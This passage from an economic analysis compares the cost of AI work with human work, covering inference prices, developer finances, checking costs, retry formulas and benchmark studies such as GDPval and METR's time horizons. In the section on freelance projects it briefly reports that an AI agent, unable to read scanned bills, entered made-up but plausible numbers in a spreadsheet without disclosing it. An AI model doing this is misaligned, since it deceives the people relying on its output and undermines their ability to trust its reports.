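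Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. This lowers the cost of creating a model but not the cost of running it, so multiplying the two rates would greatly exaggerate the fall in the cost of an answer.

### Do customers pay what AI costs?

If investors have been paying part of the cost of AI, prices could jump when they stop. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, which implies that it spent $2.7 billion on inference. Customers therefore covered the cost of running the models but not the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training, and the company made a large loss.

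The accounts that Anthropic published in late 2026, before selling shares to the public, show a stronger business. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

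According to the investor research site Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. But even if the entire $9.9 billion had gone to inference, 42 percent of revenue would have been left over. Anthropic's prices are therefore, on average, well above the cost of the compute that serves its customers, although some subscriptions could still lose money.

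Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. So far, investors have paid for little of what its customers use. This may not be true of other companies. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models also have a gross margin of about 50 percent, while the makers of Kimi K2.6 sell it close to cost.

The bigger financial risk is in the future. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for such commitments. If demand is lower than expected, prices might well fall faster for a while, because a company that has already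 committed to the chips does better selling their use at almost any price than leaving them idle. The fall would slow later, once investors stopped paying for new chips.

### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Anthropic's accounts also contain evidence that compute is scarce. About half of the quarter's compute bill, $5 billion, went on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones, according to the filing. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of this extra cost. Yet price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, or roughly 3 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Competition apparently kept Anthropic from passing on its higher costs.

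In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a wider shortage. It estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It concluded that tokens from large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller models. But list prices have since fallen, with OpenAI's cuts in July and September among the largest.

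Better algorithms may explain how the price of a fixed level of performance can keep falling during a shortage of chips. If each year's models need a third of the compute for the same quality of output, 3.4-fold growth in capacity allows about tenfold growth in output, which matches the growth in demand. The 4.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November would allow nearly fourteenfold. This arithmetic is rough, partly because the demand figures mix tokens from small and large models. The saving also doesn't extend to buyers who always want the largest model.

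Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

A memory shortage would make agents especially expensive to run. NVIDIA's B300 chip has 50 percent more memory than its B200, but in Quilici and colleagues' tests it could cache about twice as much text, 43 million tokens against 22 million. The model's weights take up the same space on either chip, so all the extra memory goes to the cache. Only 73 percent of the B200's input was in fast memory, compared with 91 percent for the B300, even though the B200 was serving half as many sessions.

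Electrical power limits how many chips can run. Quilici and colleagues consider it a tighter constraint than money for the leading developers. Such a limit makes efficient chips more valuable and could keep rental prices high even as chips become cheaper to manufacture.

### Savings that run out

Several of the techniques that made AI cheaper have limits. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to four halved its size twice, and it can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. A cache that already supplies 92 percent of the input can save at most the remaining 8 percent. Batching stops helping when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a model that already activates only 3 percent of its weights can't repeat the thirtyfold saving from not activating the rest.

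Gundlach and colleagues saw signs in mid-2025 that the steep fall in price across all models was slowing toward the rate for open models. They still saw room for distillation, more efficient reasoning, and new designs that generate many tokens at once. These depend on research that may not succeed, so past rates predict them less reliably than they predict the gradual improvement of chips.

### The electricity bill

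Energy sets a floor under the price of any computation. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. The trade site Forkast reports a best result of 91,507 agents per megawatt on NVIDIA's GB300, with each agent generating 20 tokens a second. That works out to about 11 watts per agent. The test measures only the power that the processors and their memory draw. Doubling the figure to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment gives about 22 watts.

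An agent that writes without pause at this speed produces 72,000 tokens in an hour, using about 0.2 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same output costs 29 cents from Kimi K2.6, a somewhat smaller model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $4 per million output tokens, and $1.44 from Opus 5.5. Electricity is therefore less than 1 percent of either price, even before the charge for input is added. The chips cost far more than the power they use.

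If energy efficiency stopped improving, the 29 cents could fall by a factor of about 130 before it reached the cost of the electricity. That would take less than two years at the thirteenfold rate. But the electricity cost also falls as chips and models become more efficient. Forkast reports that the GB300 serves about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, and a smaller model that does the same work needs less energy on any chip.

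The human brain uses roughly 20 watts, about as much power as one of these agents. The test measures how fast the agents write, not how much they accomplish, so it doesn't show that the two do equal work for their energy. Human-level thought might also be physically possible on less than 20 watts. The energy a brain uses has almost no bearing on what people charge for their work.

### Years to parity

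For work that AI can do well but only at great expense, the rate of decline determines how soon it costs the same as a person. If the AI's cost falls at a constant log rate r and pay stays the same, the time to parity in years is

t = ln(c) / r

where c is the starting cost ratio, counting failed attempts but not human checking. An AI that costs ten times a person's pay has to close a gap of ln 10, or 2.30. At thirteenfold a year, r is 2.56 and parity takes 0.9 years. The table gives the number of years for other cases, including the fourfold projection and Zhu's index of the whole market.

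| Yearly fall in AI's cost | Starting at 10 times pay | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteenfold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Fourfold | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.51 in logs (1.7-fold) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The starting cost matters less than the rate. Multiplying the starting cost by ten delays parity by less than a year in the top row and by four and a half years in the bottom row. By the same formula, if the end of subsidies or a shortage doubled all prices, parity would come ln 2 / r years later, which is about three months at the thirteenfold rate and 16 months at Zhu's.

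Constant pay is a reasonable simplification when AI's cost falls quickly. If wages rise 3 percent a year, the slowest case for reaching a tenfold gap shortens from 4.5 years to 4.3, and the fastest hardly changes. Wages could also fall as AI takes over more work. If they fell 10 percent a year, the slowest case would lengthen to 5.7 years, because AI's cost would have to fall further to produce the same gap.

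A constant rate of decline is harder to defend. Roodman and Bye report that the decline slows as a capability ages, so a tenfold gap closes in about seven months if the AI has only just become capable of the work, but takes 18 months if it has been capable for two years.

The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls with the price of AI, but the cost of human checking doesn't. If checking costs half as much as doing the job, the AI's cost has to fall to half the person's pay to reach parity, which adds three months at the thirteenfold rate. If checking costs as much as doing the job, no fall in the price of tokens will bring parity.

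## What does a finished task cost when an AI does it, and when a person does?

Whether AI is cheaper than a person depends partly on who the person is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of $73.94 an hour is the average cost of a US professional, a category that includes engineers. Freelancers often cost far less. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, or about $22 an hour. The 358 freelancers they recruited had previously earned about $10 an hour on Upwork ($23,364 for 2,341 hours), which suggests that many live in countries with low wages.

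At these three rates, ten hours of work would cost $739, $219 or $100. An AI that finished the job for $150 would cost much less than the US professional but more than the cheapest freelancer.

### Attempts, checks and failures

Suppose each attempt by an AI costs c for inference and v for someone to check the result, and succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the employer discards the work and tries again. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p the employer is then back at the start, so

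N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs c + v, so the expected cost per accepted result is

(c + v) / p

A task might cost $240 when a person does it, which is about three and a quarter hours at the US professional rate. If an AI attempt costs $6, checking it costs $30 (about 24 minutes), and half the attempts succeed, then an accepted result costs $36 / 0.5, or $72, on average. The cost ratio, including failures and checking, is 30 percent.

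If the price of inference fell by 90 percent, the finished task would still cost $61.20. At the original price, if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the AI would cost $360 per finished task, more than the person. The AI breaks even at a success rate of 15 percent ($36 / $240), and free inference would lower that only to 12.5 percent.

The table shows the same task priced at the freelance rates. In the third column, the checker earns the same as the worker the AI would replace, and in the last column, a US professional does the checking.

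| Hourly cost of the worker | Person does the task | AI, checked at the same rate | AI, checked by a US professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.94 | $240 | $72 | $72 |
| $22 | $71 | $30 | $72 |
| $10 | $32 | $20 | $72 |

An employer saves nothing by switching from a $22 freelancer to an AI if they would trust the freelancer's work unchecked but want a US professional to check the AI's. If the freelancer's work needed the same $30 check, it would cost $101 and the AI would be cheaper again. Token prices also matter more where labor is cheap. If the checker earns $10 an hour, a check costs about $4 and inference $6, so a 90 percent cut in the price of inference would lower the cost of a result from $20 to about $9.

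The formula assumes that retries are independent, which is optimistic, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, at a total cost of $75, but failed one task all three times. If failures were independent, the chance of that happening on any of the tasks would have been only about 1 percent.

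In the worst case, the AI always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half. Retrying then wastes money, so the employer should try each task once and give the failures to a person. The expected cost is c + v + (1 − p)h, where h is the person's cost, or $156 in the example. With an average success rate of 50 percent, the expected cost can therefore be anywhere from $72 to $156, depending on how much retrying helps.

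In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure, c / p, which leaves out checking. For each problem in a benchmark, they take the lower of this figure and a human expert's fee, then average over the problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the average was $2.03 per problem with OpenAI's o3-mini and $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model costs almost nothing to run, so most of the $15.33 must be experts' fees for problems it could rarely or never solve. The measure assumes that someone knows in advance which problems to send to the expert and can recognize a correct answer for free.

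### Setup and unnoticed errors

Before an AI can do a task regularly, someone has to connect it to the company's files, write instructions and test it. If this setup costs $20,000, it adds $200 to the cost of each result when there are 100 results, which makes the AI in the example more expensive than the person. With 10,000 results, it adds only $2 to each.

Checkers also miss things. Let m be the share of bad results that the checker accepts, D the damage each of them causes, S the setup cost and n the number of accepted results. The full cost per accepted result is then

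[c + v + (1 − p)mD] / [p + (1 − p)m] + S/n

Leaving setup costs aside, suppose the checker accepts one in ten of the AI's bad results, and each one accepted costs the employer $2,000. The employer pays for fewer retries, so the cost of inference and checking falls from $72 to $65 per accepted result. But one accepted result in eleven is now bad, which adds $182 and brings the total to $247. An employer who looked only at the AI bill and the checker's hours would conclude that careless checking saved money.

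People make unnoticed errors too. If one in fifty of the person's results did the same damage, the person would cost $280 once that damage was counted, and the AI would still be slightly cheaper. A fair comparison needs both error rates, and employers seldom know either one precisely.

### Seventy-six cents of inference and $86 of review

Most studies that compare the cost of AI and human work leave out the cost of checking. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), includes it. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, with reference files and a finished human version. Other experts in the same occupations then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which.

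On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, a person took an average of 404 minutes, which cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the person on inference alone, so an attempt cost about 76 cents.

The experts preferred GPT-5's version 39 percent of the time. If the employer keeps retrying until a version is preferred, the formula gives a cost of $86.76 / 0.39, or about $222. Patwardhan and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 1.63. If the employer tries only once and then has a person do the work, the factor drops to 1.18. If inference had been free, the factor of 1.63 would have been about 1 percent higher.

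Counting only inference, the older GPT-4o was over 5,000 times cheaper than a person. But it won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons, and with review and retries it cost almost twice as much as the person. Each task would have needed $86 of review even if the model had won every time, so the cost would have fallen only by a factor of 4.2, and employers could save more only by spending less on review.

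Using loaded labor costs would barely change these results. Wages make up about 68 percent of what a US professional costs an employer, so the $361 would become roughly $530. The reviewer's cost would rise in the same proportion, so the factor of 1.63 would stay about the same.

The standard for success matters much more. In this calculation, a version succeeds only if it beats the work of an experienced professional, although many of the versions that failed may have been usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing versions, they called only about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. If an employer accepted all the others, the success rate would be about 82 percent and the saving would be a factor of 3.4.

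About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing versions were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. These made up just under 2 percent of everything GPT-5 produced. If each one cost $20,000, an employer who used the work without checking it would lose about $366 per task on average, more than the $361 it costs to have a person do the task.

The calculation also makes the AI look worse than it would in practice, because it doesn't account for reviewers getting faster with experience or for the money employers often spend on reviewing human work. But the tasks came with unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Writing full instructions takes a person's time, which the calculation doesn't include.

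### Projects from the freelance market

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with 48 people hired through Upwork on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, with three people per task. On tasks that both finished successfully, the agents took 88 percent less time. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task. An open-source agent cost $0.94 per task running on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4, so a person cost 10 to 26 times as much. In GDPval, a person cost 474 times as much.

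These costs exclude checking, and the agents' work badly needed it. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the people's. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it put made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Because the freelancers' pay is low, replacing them with agents leaves little money for checking. If half the attempts succeed at $2.39 each, the agent is cheaper than the freelancer only if checking each attempt costs less than about $10, which buys eight minutes of a US professional's time.

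The Remote Labor Index uses larger projects. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. In November, Anthropic reported the latest score, 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

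Inference is a substantial cost on projects of this size. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Suppose a client spends the full $150 on one attempt and, if it fails, pays a freelancer the average $632.60. At Fable 5's success rate, the expected cost is $683, so hiring the freelancer from the start would be cheaper. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the expected cost falls to $521, which is 18 percent less than the freelancer's fee.

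The $150 is a ceiling that many projects didn't reach, so the AI's actual costs are probably lower. But the calculation assumes that an AI is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects, which made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of completing the whole set of projects when a client uses the cheapest successful method for each one. The measure counts a failed AI attempt as no saving, but the attempt is a loss, because the client has paid for it and still needs a freelancer. Autoflation also leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work. Evaluators took only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with the professional's finished version, which a real client would not have.

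### When an AI does the checking

If human checking is the main cost, having an AI check the work could reduce it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the judge's threshold on older models until it accepted about as many projects as the human evaluators did. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent.

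At least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 work that this judge accepted was therefore bad. If the judge accepted all the good work, it wrongly approved only about 12 percent of the failures, but nearly all of GPT-5.5's attempts failed, so even that small share outnumbered the successes. With a model that succeeded half the time, only about 11 percent of the work the same judge accepted would be bad.

If a $3 AI check that makes errors at this rate replaces the $30 human check in the running example, the cost of inference and checking falls from $72 to $16 per accepted result. Assuming the human checker would have caught every error, the AI check is the better choice if an unnoticed error costs less than about $500. So AI checking suits high-volume routine work where mistakes are cheap to fix, and is much harder to justify for a tax filing or a bridge design.

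An AI checker may also share the weaknesses of the AI it checks. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, the checker has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. Software tests and computer-checked proofs don't have this weakness, so checking can be cheap and reliable where a program can verify exactly what the employer wants.

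Another option is to have an AI criticize the work before a person sees it. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, results improved when a second agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. By contrast, Erol and colleagues found that having a model revise its own answers, or taking a majority vote among several, rarely justified the extra cost.

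The difference may come partly from what they counted. When checking is free, doubling the cost of inference pays off only if the success rate also doubles. In the running example, where each attempt also needs a $30 human check, it pays off if the success rate rises from 50 to just over 58 percent. Employers therefore have a reason to spend more on inference when human checking is expensive.

### Physics calculations and research work

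The most favorable recent results for AI come from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations from specialists, all with unpublished answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no human hints, got 49 right for a total of $116.28, or $2.37 per correct answer. Eight hours of work at the average US professional rate cost $592, so the AI's cost was about 0.4 percent of the person's, including failed attempts but not the cost of checking the answers. A world expert probably costs more than the average professional, which would make the ratio lower.

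The researchers could grade the answers cheaply because the specialists had already solved the problems. Several of the specialists' solutions contained errors, though, which were noticed only when Astra's correct answers disagreed with them. A physicist with a new problem has no answer to compare against. If checking took two hours, a correct answer from Astra would cost about $153 and the cost ratio would be 26 percent.

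Checking also changes which model is cheapest. Before checking is counted, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs less than Astra per solved problem: it solved 27 for $37.42, or $1.39 each. But it takes nearly twice as many attempts per correct answer, and someone has to check each attempt. Astra is cheaper once a check costs more than about $1.20, roughly a minute of a professional's time.

These are well-defined calculations, and Chandra and colleagues stress that a physicist's job also includes choosing the problem and turning it into something calculable. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly conclude that even high scores on two broader benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

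Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context themselves, and the graders apply the standard they expect of human work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 percent for Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that test met the standard for an employee on any task. The scores measure only quality, not the cost of inference or checking.

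An average score of 82 percent is very different from a success rate of 82 percent. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, shows the same gap. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4 percent but passed only 45.9 percent of the tasks. If Epoch AI accepted only finished work that met its usual standard, p would be zero for every model and the cost per accepted result would be infinite.

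In practice, an employer can have someone repair a flawed draft, which makes the total cost c + v + r, where r is the cost of the repair. In the running example, a repair that takes 40 percent as long as doing the job from scratch brings the total to $132, but one that takes just as long brings it to $276, more than the person's $240. Wang and colleagues saw some signs of both outcomes among the freelancers who chose to use AI. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than people who didn't use it, while those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7 percent more slowly, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The slower group may also have been less skilled to begin with.

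### Automating part of a task

Early estimates of which tasks were worth automating assumed that firms would automate a task entirely or not at all. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied tasks that computer vision could perform, such as inspecting products for defects. They estimated that US firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the wages paid for such work, mainly because building a system cost too much for the labor it would save.

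*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate an AI system to pay for and leave the remaining work to people. It estimates costs from experiments on how accuracy improves with more data, training and model size. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the final step to near-perfect performance can cost many times as much as everything before it. The paper estimates the benefit by calculating how much uncertainty an AI of a given accuracy leaves for a person to resolve, and assuming that the person's time falls as that uncertainty does. A firm should stop paying for more accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the labor it saves.

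They applied this model to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. For individual firms, work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The fall from 23 to 11 percent is not evidence of a trend, because the methods differed. The share rises sharply if one provider builds a system and sells it to every firm with the same task, because the setup cost is spread over many more results.

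Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often remain the cheapest choice in the long run, and that the same reasoning applies to language models. The claim about language models is less certain, because a firm that trains its own vision system pays for each gain in accuracy, while a firm that rents a general model gets much of the improvement when the developer releases a new version. For example, a client who switches from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 gets the higher success rate on freelance projects without paying directly for any training.

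## Do more capable AI agents cost more per hour of human work replaced?

An AI agent costs more to run on longer tasks, but it also replaces more in wages. Whether premise 2 holds for long tasks depends on whether the cost or the wages grow faster.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a task's length is the average time skilled people take when they succeed at it. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage.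 The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

METR's time horizon doesn't include the cost of running an agent, and METR gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off. If the horizon and the cost of a task at the horizon both grew tenfold a year, the ratio of AI cost to human cost would stay the same. If the cost grew thirtyfold instead, the ratio would triple every year, and the horizon trend would increasingly describe work that no employer would pay an agent to do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models is rising, but they measured it on fixed tests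 whose questions don't get longer, so their result doesn't show how fast the cost of a task at the horizon is growing.

### Ord's hourly cost

The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of using it on a task at its 50 percent time horizon, divided by the number of hours a person would need for that task. If an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

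Ord could not use METR's total spending as the cost, because METR sometimes spends many times more than a model needs to reach its best performance. He instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon each model achieves at different levels of spending. The human line is nearly straight, because eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one. The models' curves rise and then flatten as spending increases.

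Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The saturation point comes later, where 10 percent more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. Ord admits this second definition is somewhat arbitrary.

A human engineer cost about $120 an hour on this chart. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at the task length where it was most cost-effective and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most cost-effective length and $13 where its final plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so the total cost rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for a task 2.7 times as long.

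Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord had doubts about the chart's data, which covered few models. Ord also compared costs with horizons rather than release dates, and did not calculate a trend line. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so Ord suspected that the true costs might be several times lower. If they were a fifth of those on the chart, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 $24, both well below the cost of the engineer. Lower costs for these two models would also affect the trend, which depends heavily on them.

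### A ratio near 3 percent

A 2026 reply on LessWrong used METR's data on individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. The author selected each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of its horizon, estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens it used, and divided that by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio for current frontier models was roughly 3 percent, and the ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

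The author also asked how fast horizons would have grown if employers had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. The affordable horizon is the longest task an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within that limit. With limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. At Ord's $120 an hour, the tightest limit allows $3.75 for each hour of human work. Some models never met that limit, but enough recent ones did for the trend to continue.

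The two analyses differ so much because each point on Ord's chart shows the horizon a model reaches when no task may cost more than a given amount. Suppose an agent completes two-hour tasks for $2 each and some eight-hour tasks for $20. Raising the limit from $5 to $20 doesn't affect the two-hour tasks, but it adds successes at eight hours, which lift the fitted curve and lengthen the 50 percent horizon, say from an hour and a half to two hours. By Ord's method, the hourly cost is then $20 divided by two hours, or $10, although the two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour.

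Something like this happened with GPT-5. In the reply's data, it completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but its time horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10 per task. Most of the gain in horizon from raising the limit above $10 came from successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon.

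This criticism is right about the level of costs. An employer with a two-hour task cares what that task costs, and the limit needed to reproduce METR's headline score is a poor estimate of that. Even with Ord's method, the reply's newer data give hourly costs of $5 to $59, all below the engineer's $120.

### Failures, prices and checking

The 3 percent leaves out failed attempts. At a model's horizon, half the attempts fail. If a failure costs as much as a success and retries are independent, including failures doubles the ratio to 6 percent. If a failure costs three times as much as a success, because the agent keeps trying until its budget runs out, the ratio is 12 percent. When the author repeated the analysis with failures included, median costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, and changed little for most other models, but there was still no upward trend.

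Retries are far from independent, however, as Kryukov and Petrov's tests also suggested. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the mixed tasks succeed half the time. Then a first attempt at a random task has a 50 percent chance of success, but if it fails, a second attempt has only a 17 percent chance, because GPT-5 probably can't do the task.

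A second attempt with a 17 percent chance of success is worth making if it costs 3 percent as much as the person's work. But someone also has to check the result, and in OpenAI's GDPval study, review cost about 24 percent as much as the human work. That raises the cost of the attempt to about 27 percent, which is too much for a 17 percent chance of success. If the employer tries once and gives the failures to a person, the total is about 77 percent of the human cost (3 for inference, 24 for review and 50 for the person's work). METR's tasks avoid most of the review cost because they are scored automatically, but METR found that success rates drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead.

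The reply's prices are also estimates. The author multiplied each run's tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. METR had recorded the exact cost for a few tasks, and the estimates were reasonably close. The human times used in the ratio are probably too high, because METR's contractors had little background on each task, and METR thinks they took longer than a professional who knows the project would.

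*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn 3 percent into anything from 1.3 to 7 percent. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which gives some support to the reply's claim about the trend.

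Ord's measure is more sensitive to errors in the horizon estimate because it divides by the horizon. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If reaching that horizon cost $100 per task, the hourly cost could be from about $1.50 to $19.

None of these corrections makes the hourly cost rise with capability, but they do make the 3 percent figure much less impressive for work that someone has to review.

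### How long a high price lasts

Ord has also argued that the way developers now improve models keeps running costs high. They rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. On Ord's account, this helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which customers pay for each time they use the model. Ord estimated that this kind of training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation to run the model.

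Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. It is also cautious about the 10,000 figure, because Ord read it off a few points on OpenAI charts with unlabeled axes. Ord's cost analysis included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how quickly the same ability became cheaper afterward. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

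At those rates, even the agent in Ord's most expensive case, at $350 an hour, would match the cost of a $120-an-hour engineer in five and a half to eight months. Its cost would have to fall by a factor of 2.9.

Ord could answer that the delay will grow if each new frontier model initially costs a higher multiple of human pay. If that multiple tripled every year, the wait for an affordable version would lengthen by six to eight months with each year of progress. The time horizons of affordable agents would then double every five to six months instead of every 3.6, which is noticeably slower but still fast.

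Epoch AI adds that its rate might not last. Small models may lack the capacity for general agentic work however well developers train them, and distilled models tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

### Work that is never finished

Unlike fixing a bug, making a program faster has no definite end point, so it has no single cost. For such work, METR (2026) proposed a different measure in July 2026, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

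METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1 percent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then started six agents from a record of about 86 seconds and spent more than $10,000 running them. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000.

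The apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The older models could not do this work at any affordable price, while the newer ones did it more cheaply than people for budgets up to a few thousand dollars. An agent that beats a person with the first $1,000 can't just do the same with the next $1,000, because it soon runs out of the kinds of improvement it can find. METR therefore concluded that agents working alone would not dramatically speed up progress on NanoGPT.

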